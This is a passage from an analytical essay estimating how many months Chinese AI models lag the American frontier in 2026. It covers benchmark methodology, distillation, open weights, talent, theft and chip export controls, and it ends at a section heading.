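The figures above measure past gaps, but Scaling01 also projected future ones by extending the Chinese trend lines to 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own trend reaches that score in late December 2026, Z.ai's at the end of December, and the trend of the best Chinese models as a group in March 2027. The article counts from the release of Mythos Preview in April, which gives gaps of 8.6, 8.8 and 11 months. Catch-up time is counted from the launch of Kimi K3, which gives between five and eight months. The projections assume that Chinese developers keep improving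 at their past rate, which might not hold if American developers stopped.

Estimates of the lag from the end of 2026 are close to its average before Kimi K3. ChinaTalk put it at about 6 to 7 months. 80,000 Hours found that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier. So Kimi K3 briefly shortened the lag in months but did not begin a rapid convergence.

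The longest recent figure, nine months, is a forecast, so it does not belong in an average of measured lags. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and the state of China's own chip technology.

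### Percentages that do not convert into months

Over the same period, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", as China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 percent. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the scores behind this percentage. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, about 39 more than the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0.

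These points are Elo ratings, a system from chess. People compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the ratings are set so that the difference between them predicts how often each model wins:

chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

With a difference of 39 points, people would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 of 100 comparisons, which is a small but real advantage.

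The 2.7 percent has no such meaning, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage gap would fall to 1.6 percent, and if they subtracted 1,000 points, it would rise to about 8 percent. The predictions and the American lead would be the same in both cases.

The ratings can be roughly converted into months. In February 2025, according to Caixin Global, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and was 0.4 percent behind OpenAI's o1, which puts o1 at about 1,406. By March 2026 the top rating was 1,503, so the frontier had gained about 97 points in 13 months, or 7.5 a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap equals about five months. This figure is approximate because ratings drift as new models and voters arrive, but it agrees with the lags from other methods. The gap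 that Stanford called effectively closed had grown since February 2025, from about 6 points to 39.

A score out of 100 has a natural zero, but percentage gaps between such scores can mislead as well. Suppose a leader scores 80, then 95, then 99 on a test at six-month intervals, and the follower always scores what the leader scored six months earlier:

| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap in percent | Lag in months |
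|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 50 | 38 | 6 |
| After 6 months | 95 | 80 | 16 | 6 |
| After 12 months | 99 | 95 | 4 | 6 |

The percentage gap almost disappears because the test has few questions left that the leader gets wrong, even though the follower is as far behind in time as before.

Something like this may explain the figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) says that Bloomberg Intelligence found an average performance gap of 10 to 15 percent over a year, which then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June 2026. China Daily reported that the gap reached 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. If Chinese developers had really closed four fifths of the gap since the start of the year, the lag in months should have shrunk sharply too. The estimates made at the end of 2026,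 which put the lag at about six months, suggest that it did not.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index looked similarly close in August. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Converting that difference into a lead in time requires knowing how long the frontier took to gain those 3 points.

Opinions that give the lead in months can be just as hard to interpret. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed from two or three years to two or three months, roughly one generation of models. He did not say how he measured it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, noted that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models behind, while people kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Percentage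 gaps that shrink towards zero make that description easy to believe.

### What could make the measured lag wrong

A model tuned to do well on public benchmarks will look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, which suggests that open-weight developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's wider set.

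| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics competition) | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | not reported |
| PortBench (private, software engineering) | 78% | 44% | 41% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on the public mathematics competition but did far worse on the two tests that CAISI described as held out. Tuning to the public test would produce this pattern, but so would an easy public test. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and much weaker American model, also got 93 percent on the mathematics competition, so it cannot distinguish a frontier model from one several months behind. The held-out tests are also harder, and the results do not show how much of the difference comes from secrecy and how much from difficulty. Under either explanation,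 easy public benchmarks understate the lead.

Leading developers tune their models for benchmarks too. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* called the practice an industry standard and reported that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Tuning therefore distorts the measured lag only to the extent that followers do more of it than leaders. Interconnects thought the GLM-5.3 model was probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol, so a lag measured on coding alone may understate how far behind it is in general ability.

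The matching method counts from a model's release date, but a developer can use the model internally before then. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If that was the same model, counting from February makes the lag at its level six weeks longer. Scaling01 thought that more thorough safety testing by American developers could hide about a month of their lead. American developers may also hold back their best models for long periods because the models can help with cyberattacks.

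The internal date is the relevant one for plans concerned with AI speeding up AI research, because a developer can use a model for research as soon as its staff have it. Chinese developers also hold models back. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. Using internal dates therefore changes the lead only by the difference between the two countries' delays, which nobody outside the companies knows.

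Most comparisons leave out how much a model costs to run, and Chinese models are often cheaper. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index at 68 cents per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 per task. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones.

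The American lead is shorter than it looks when measured by what a user can get for a fixed budget. Scaling01 argued that in a race between countries, cost instead makes the lead longer. Kimi K3 may be nearly twice the size of Opus 4.8, which makes its higher scores on some benchmarks less impressive, and it also reasons less efficiently. A country with fewer and older chips can run fewer copies of a model of a given quality. Prices do not show which view is right, because a company can sell access for less, or much more, than it costs to provide.

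CAISI is a US government body, and no one else can run some of its tests. In a forum discussion of its result, titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter noted that a less charitable reader would see an American agency finding American models best on its own private tests. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

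CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model correctly. Outsiders still cannot check its private tests. The best evidence that CAISI's tests are not badly skewed is that Epoch, which is not a government agency, found an average lag of six months under its stricter rule, using public scores. The developers' own figures deserve more suspicion, since both Z.ai and DeepSeek reported lags several months shorter than outside testers found.

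### A defensible range

| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | United States and China, ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Closed and open-weight models, ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, ECI | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | United States and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 16 benchmarks | 8 |
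| CAISI | June 2026 | United States and GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, as NDTV reported | By July 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | United States and Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ChinaTalk | Late 2026 | United States and China | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | United States and China, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

A reasonable estimate of the national lead in 2026 is four to eight months, or six or seven months as a single figure. Estimates are closer to four months in the weeks after a strong Chinese release, and closer to eight on CAISI's private tests. Some of the nine estimates share data, especially the ECI scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

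The figures do not show a clear trend. UK AISI and CAISI both found shorter lags over time, but Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four. The lag at the level of GPT-4 was much longer than any later lag, but it is a single case from a time when few Chinese companies were building such models.

Marsh's Plan B needs at least a year, which is one and a half to three times the measured lead. Amodei hopes for a delay of up to two years, which is three to six times the measured lead. Correcting the errors that understate the lead could reduce the shortfall but probably not eliminate it. Adding the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview to CAISI's eight months, the longest lag measured in 2026, gives about nine and a half months. Of the models matched since 2023, only GPT-4 is known to have taken more than a year to match.

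## How followers catch up

Chinese developers stayed four to eight months behind the American frontier in 2026 with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can stay close on a smaller budget because the leader has already done part of the work.

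Followers can save a lot of money by skipping the leader's failed experiments. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and much less for the final training run of the model they release. Suppose a leader tests ten methods at $10 million each, finds one that works, and spends $50 million on the final run, for a total of $150 million. A follower that knows which method worked can test only that one before its final run, for a total of $60 million.

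Followers can also save by waiting for training to become cheaper, starting from a model that someone else has published, training on a stronger model's answers, hiring people who know the leader's methods, or stealing. Most of these require someone ahead to copy from. A follower can also improve its methods through its own research, which does not depend on a leader.

### Published methods and the knowledge that something works

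A follower can learn from the leader's papers and also from the fact that the leader succeeded. Epoch AI compares the second effect to the four-minute mile. Once one developer shows that a result is possible, others put serious effort into reproducing it because they no longer fear wasting that effort.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives a rough idea of how fast followers can catch up. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew the outline of its design but not the details built a system that came fairly close to it. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimated that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train.

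Something similar happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several developers had their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks, according to word of mouth reported in Epoch AI's article. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lag would be longer.

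Even a follower that understands a new method on the day of release has to train a model with it. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead. The follower also has to work out the details the leader didn't publish. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying, they have to do most of the search themselves.

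The leaders also learn from the followers, since they read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models in detail. Epoch AI therefore doubted that copying methods gives followers enough of an advantage to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A follower can also wait, because the cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year as developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that most of these improvements cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of two, and an occasional one by a factor of ten. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year, and he guessed that by 2025 the factor was about four.

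This figure gives a rough estimate of how far behind a poorer developer would be if it relied on falling costs alone. If both developers spend their whole budgets on training and benefit equally from each improvement,

lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost × yearly growth in budgets)

If the leader has ten times the follower's budget and costs fall by a factor of four a year, the lag is about 20 months when both budgets stay constant. If both budgets double every year, the lag is about 13 months, because the follower can afford the leader's old model sooner.

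Both results are much longer than the lags that testers measured in 2026. The formula also understates the follower's lag, because leaders keep many of their improvements secret. Falling costs therefore explain why a follower with a tenth of the budget can reach the leader's level one or two years later, but Chinese developers must have had other help to get within eight months.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

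The best-known case of catching up began in December 2024, when DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, released a model called V3. In January 2025 it released R1, which added reasoning to V3. Investors reacted, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost about 17 percent of its market value.

DeepSeek's paper put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, and much of the alarm came from comparing this with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei accepted the figure for the sake of argument but objected to the comparison, because the $6 million covered only one training run. It left out the research that led to the model, the company's other training runs and most of the cost of its chips. According to reports that Amodei could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that the number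 of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

Amodei argued that V3's training cost should be compared with the cost of training a single American model. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars. At the usual rate of decline in training costs, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by January 2025. Amodei judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than its American predecessors.

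Eight times $6 million is $48 million, or roughly "a few tens of millions," so on these numbers V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. Amodei described V3 as close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a good deal less cost.

He did credit DeepSeek with real inventions. Its engineers had found a better way to manage the key-value cache, the memory where a model stores its intermediate results for the text so far, and had pushed further with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs at any moment. In his view, the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

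Amodei found R1 less interesting as engineering than V3, although R1 was the model that frightened investors. R1 essentially reproduced o1 about four months after o1's preview. He thought this was probably very cheap to do once DeepSeek had V3, because reasoning training was new and every developer was still spending little on it. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this advantage to disappear as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

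Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. But the later record fits his account better than the idea that DeepSeek no longer needed money. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, falls within the range Amodei gave for V3 fifteen months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer in July, at about five months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly because it is much larger. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, as scaling01 pointed out, so it is a poor example of catching up through efficiency.

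### Open-weight models

DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, and some Chinese rivals followed its example. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day of its release and avoid the cost of the initial training, which is usually the most expensive single run. DeepSeek itself did this when it built a set of small reasoning models on Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba.

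Open weights mainly help companies that are far behind. The best open models are a few months behind the frontier, and a newcomer can start from one of them. The leading Chinese developers gain much less, because the best open model is often their own. The supply of strong open models could also shrink. Since the middle of 2024, Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed while publishing others.

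### What distillation saves

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on data from a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher writes answers, shows its reasoning or grades the student's attempts. Good training data is otherwise slow and expensive to produce, so distillation can let the developer shorten or skip some phases of training. Companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

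Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) stressed that it is only one part of a larger training process that the follower still has to build. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once served on OpenAI's board.

The amount of data can be small. DeepSeek's researchers trained their small reasoning models on about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from R1. Their results also give some idea of what survives the transfer:

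| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Student | 14 billion | 94% | 59% |
| Student | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

Distillation preserved mathematical skill much better than scientific knowledge. A student model with a fifth of its teacher's active parameters scored only about 4 points below the teacher in mathematics. On four-choice science questions, the smallest student scored only 9 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A distilled model can therefore nearly match its teacher on one test and be much weaker on another.

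Epoch AI looked for distilled models that kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training, so distillation alone probably saved less. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56 percent of comparisons.

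From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs by several times, but not ten times. If it cut the requirement by a factor of four, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would still need 2.5 times its budget. By the formula above, it would lag by about eight months if budgets stayed constant and five if they doubled every year. These lags match the measured ones, which is encouraging but could be luck, because the factors of four for falling costs and for distillation are both guesses.

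### How much distillation there has been

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models.

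The company named more developers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The figures are Anthropic's own:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | disclosed in February 2026 |
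| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | disclosed in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days. If that is true, some people judged Moonshot's Kimi models by answers that Claude wrote.

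These counts measure effort, and people disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies. In a September joint advisory reported by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. Anthropic attributed the Chinese companies' rapid advances "in significant part" to distillation. Toner testified in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. She added that public information was not enough to determine how much it contributes.

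Nothing published since has settled the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic's later figures total more than ten times the February figure, so Toner may have been judging a smaller practice than the one that existed by summer. But a student model does not improve in proportion to the data it is trained on, and Anthropic has reason to emphasise the threat because it competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls.

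The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the charge and said that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property very seriously, TechRadar reported. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the accusation in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

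Their article relied on Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Companies do widely distill their own models, but Anthropic had not objected to that. Three months later, Anthropic put SenseTime on its list.

Leaders can make distillation harder. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reported in October that Anthropic believed its new defences had cut data extraction by 90 to 99 percent. The company expected a permanent back-and-forth with those trying to extract data, and had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences. It had also turned away significant revenue, and the defences had blocked a small share of legitimate requests.

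The distillers may have switched to another company's models. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that the claim came largely from anonymous sources and that nobody had published technical evidence for it. If the claim is correct, one company's defences protect the national lead only when the other American companies' defences are as good.

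Keeping a model private is the surest defence against distillation, because a follower can distill only a model it can query. This matters to plans such as Greenblatt's Plan C or *AI 2027*, where the most dangerous model may exist only inside the leading company. Distilling the company's public models would still help a follower, but not enough to match the private one.

### Hired staff and stolen secrets

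A private model can still leak through theft or departing employees. Toner calls a developer's unpublished methods its algorithmic secrets. They include the model's design, the order of its training steps and practical know-how. A secret can be as short as one sentence, and researchers often remember these secrets when they change employers.

An employee hired from a leading developer can pass on what they know in a day and spare the follower the failed experiments that led to that knowledge, but the follower still has to run the training. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time hiring has saved Chinese developers. Epoch AI doubted that hiring favours them much, because researchers also move towards the richest companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The vast majority of Chinese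 AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Hiring probably does more to shorten company leads. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from the same pool in the San Francisco Bay Area, and each has enough computing power to use what new hires know. If Anthropic did reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method in two weeks, an American rival can reproduce a breakthrough much faster than any Chinese company has been shown to.

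Stealing a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, would help a follower more than any other way of catching up. The thief gets the model's full capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training takes, and can modify the model afterwards. Toner estimated that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so copying it out unnoticed is difficult but possible.

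Theft would be the worst case for a leader that wanted to pause. If a follower stole the leader's best model, it would catch up almost immediately, however large the last measured lag was. The follower would still need enough chips to run the model at a useful scale, and it would not necessarily learn how to train the next one, although it could build on the stolen version.

Thieves have already taken less valuable things:

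- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and extracted information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, where he had worked. Many of them concerned Google's AI chips.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

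None of these cases, which Toner listed in her testimony, involved the weights of a frontier model, but a successful theft might stay secret. RAND found in 2024 that the leading companies could immediately improve their security in many areas.

### Copying and independent progress

Epoch AI asked whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete at the frontier. It considered three routes: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models. A route closes the gap only if it helps a follower more than it helps the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the tenfold difference remains.

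Reproduction and distillation can bring a follower close to the leader's level, but it can pass the leader only through its own inventions. So a national lead will shrink towards zero if Chinese companies erode it by copying, but could turn into a Chinese lead if they erode it through better research.

A company short of chips may invent more, both because it has to be efficient and because it can try riskier designs. Its training runs are smaller, so a failed one wastes less computing power. Besides its work on the key-value cache, DeepSeek developed a method of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that Epoch AI cited as a sign of very good research judgement.

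But testing an idea takes computing power, and some of the most important inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of computing power, developed many of the most notable advances. It concluded that developers with less computing power probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage, though it did not rule out a breakthrough. Anthropic likewise wrote in *2028* (2026) that Chinese innovations were "so far not sufficient" to overcome the shortage of computing power.

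Others give China's own research more weight. Toner told the senators that Chinese scientists are innovative and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their advances rested only on theft. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the *Fortune* commentator Mehran Gul (2026) counted dozens of capable Chinese developers, against three American companies that really contest the frontier. His most striking example is the food-delivery company Meituan, which released the model LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, and it soon became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

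LongCat shows that a Chinese company can train a popular model without American hardware. The company may still have relied on American models, because a developer can distill Claude or GPT into a model trained on Chinese chips. Popularity on a marketplace also depends on price. New Chinese developers could be appearing this quickly with or without distillation. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, but it is also on Anthropic's list of distillers.

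Test scores do not show which explanation is right either. The analyst Scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American developers' since about August to October 2025, even though the Americans had better models and more chips. This could be due to distillation, to followers knowing which direction to go in, or to heavy training on the skills the index tests. Scaling01 looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, and thought luck might also have played a part.

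A cleaner test would be to cut off the copying and see whether Chinese progress slowed. Anthropic's new defences might have provided one, but if Moonshot and DeepSeek switched to Astra, the copying never stopped. Without such a test, the best estimate is that Chinese developers stay close through both distillation and their own work. If Epoch AI's several-fold saving is right, distillation is a large part of how they do it. They still need strong researchers and a great deal of their own training, and a model as large as Kimi K3 is hard to explain without both.

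## Chip supply and export controls as a way to lengthen the lead

A Chinese developer needs chips both for its own research and for training a model on the answers of another company's model. American companies design the best AI chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Supporters of these export controls hope that an American lead in computing power will lengthen the American lead in models.

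More chips should let a developer run more experiments and train better models, and the improvement in models is regular enough to predict. As AI does more of the research, the amount of research a company can do will also depend on its chips. Anthropic concluded that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead in AI itself".

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

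In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, when it expected AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power. In the first, the US government has tightened export controls and made smuggling, the use of overseas data centres and distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing.

In the second scenario, the government has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, about the same gap that testers measured in 2026. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and it sells cheap AI services around the world.

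Anthropic thought the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" the longer lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon, but did not explain how it arrived at that estimate. It valued the lead mainly for political reasons, because it would let democracies set the rules for AI, deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Anthropic also argued that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It did not suggest in the paper that American developers slow down and use the extra months for alignment. Amodei suggested this four months later.

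Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these policies, which also include promoting American AI abroad. Other organisations have published estimates that can be used to check its main claims.

### Computing power in the two countries

Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times China's computing power is at the low end. 80,000 Hours put the figure at 16. Anthropic cited a study that projected a ratio of about 11, but only if the government tightened its export controls.

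ServerNews' Russian article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* also gives a factor of 16 and specifies that it refers to computing power for training AI. The article covers a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2022, and projected 8.8 million in 2027. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from chips designed in the United States.

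China's own chip production is small compared with American production. Anthropic cited an analysis that put the computing power of Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also estimated less than 4 percent for 2026, ServerNews reported. The Institute for Progress estimated Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of all American production. The Hudson Institute cites its estimates as the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

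High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, is a major bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make it in volume, and that the United States bars the three big foreign suppliers from selling it to China. Huawei designs its own but does not disclose who makes it.

Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next Ascend chip by nine months and presented a design for linking a million processors, but it also admitted that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei estimates that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Nobody has verified this, and Nvidia has been able to sell little there legally.

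Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expected the Chinese data centre to remain far behind until at least 2028.

### How American chips still reach Chinese developers

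Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power China had. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so the low end would be right only if almost no smuggling went undetected.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. The controls long covered only the sale of chips, not their remote use, so renting was a legal way around them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, and a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models. Most of the rented capacity that outsiders can track is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

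ChinaTalk also described an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China, so the developers must have rented them or obtained them illegally.

In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule against this kind of renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

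The rule may be hard to enforce. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, and the operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of the rented capacity could fall outside the rule. The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power.

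Legal sales have been small, partly because Beijing limited them. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is two generations behind its best chips, to approved Chinese buyers. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

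Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in one quarter, but announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If an H200 counts as one H100, the waiting chips equal about 13 percent of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

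The halt may not last. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the loudest advocate of sales to China, lost his post in November, but ChinaTalk reported that Trump soon persuaded the board to reinstate him. American officials had also approved buyers whose identities were unclear. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes one, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building when The New York Times visited.

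### Why a sixteenfold advantage gives a six-month lead

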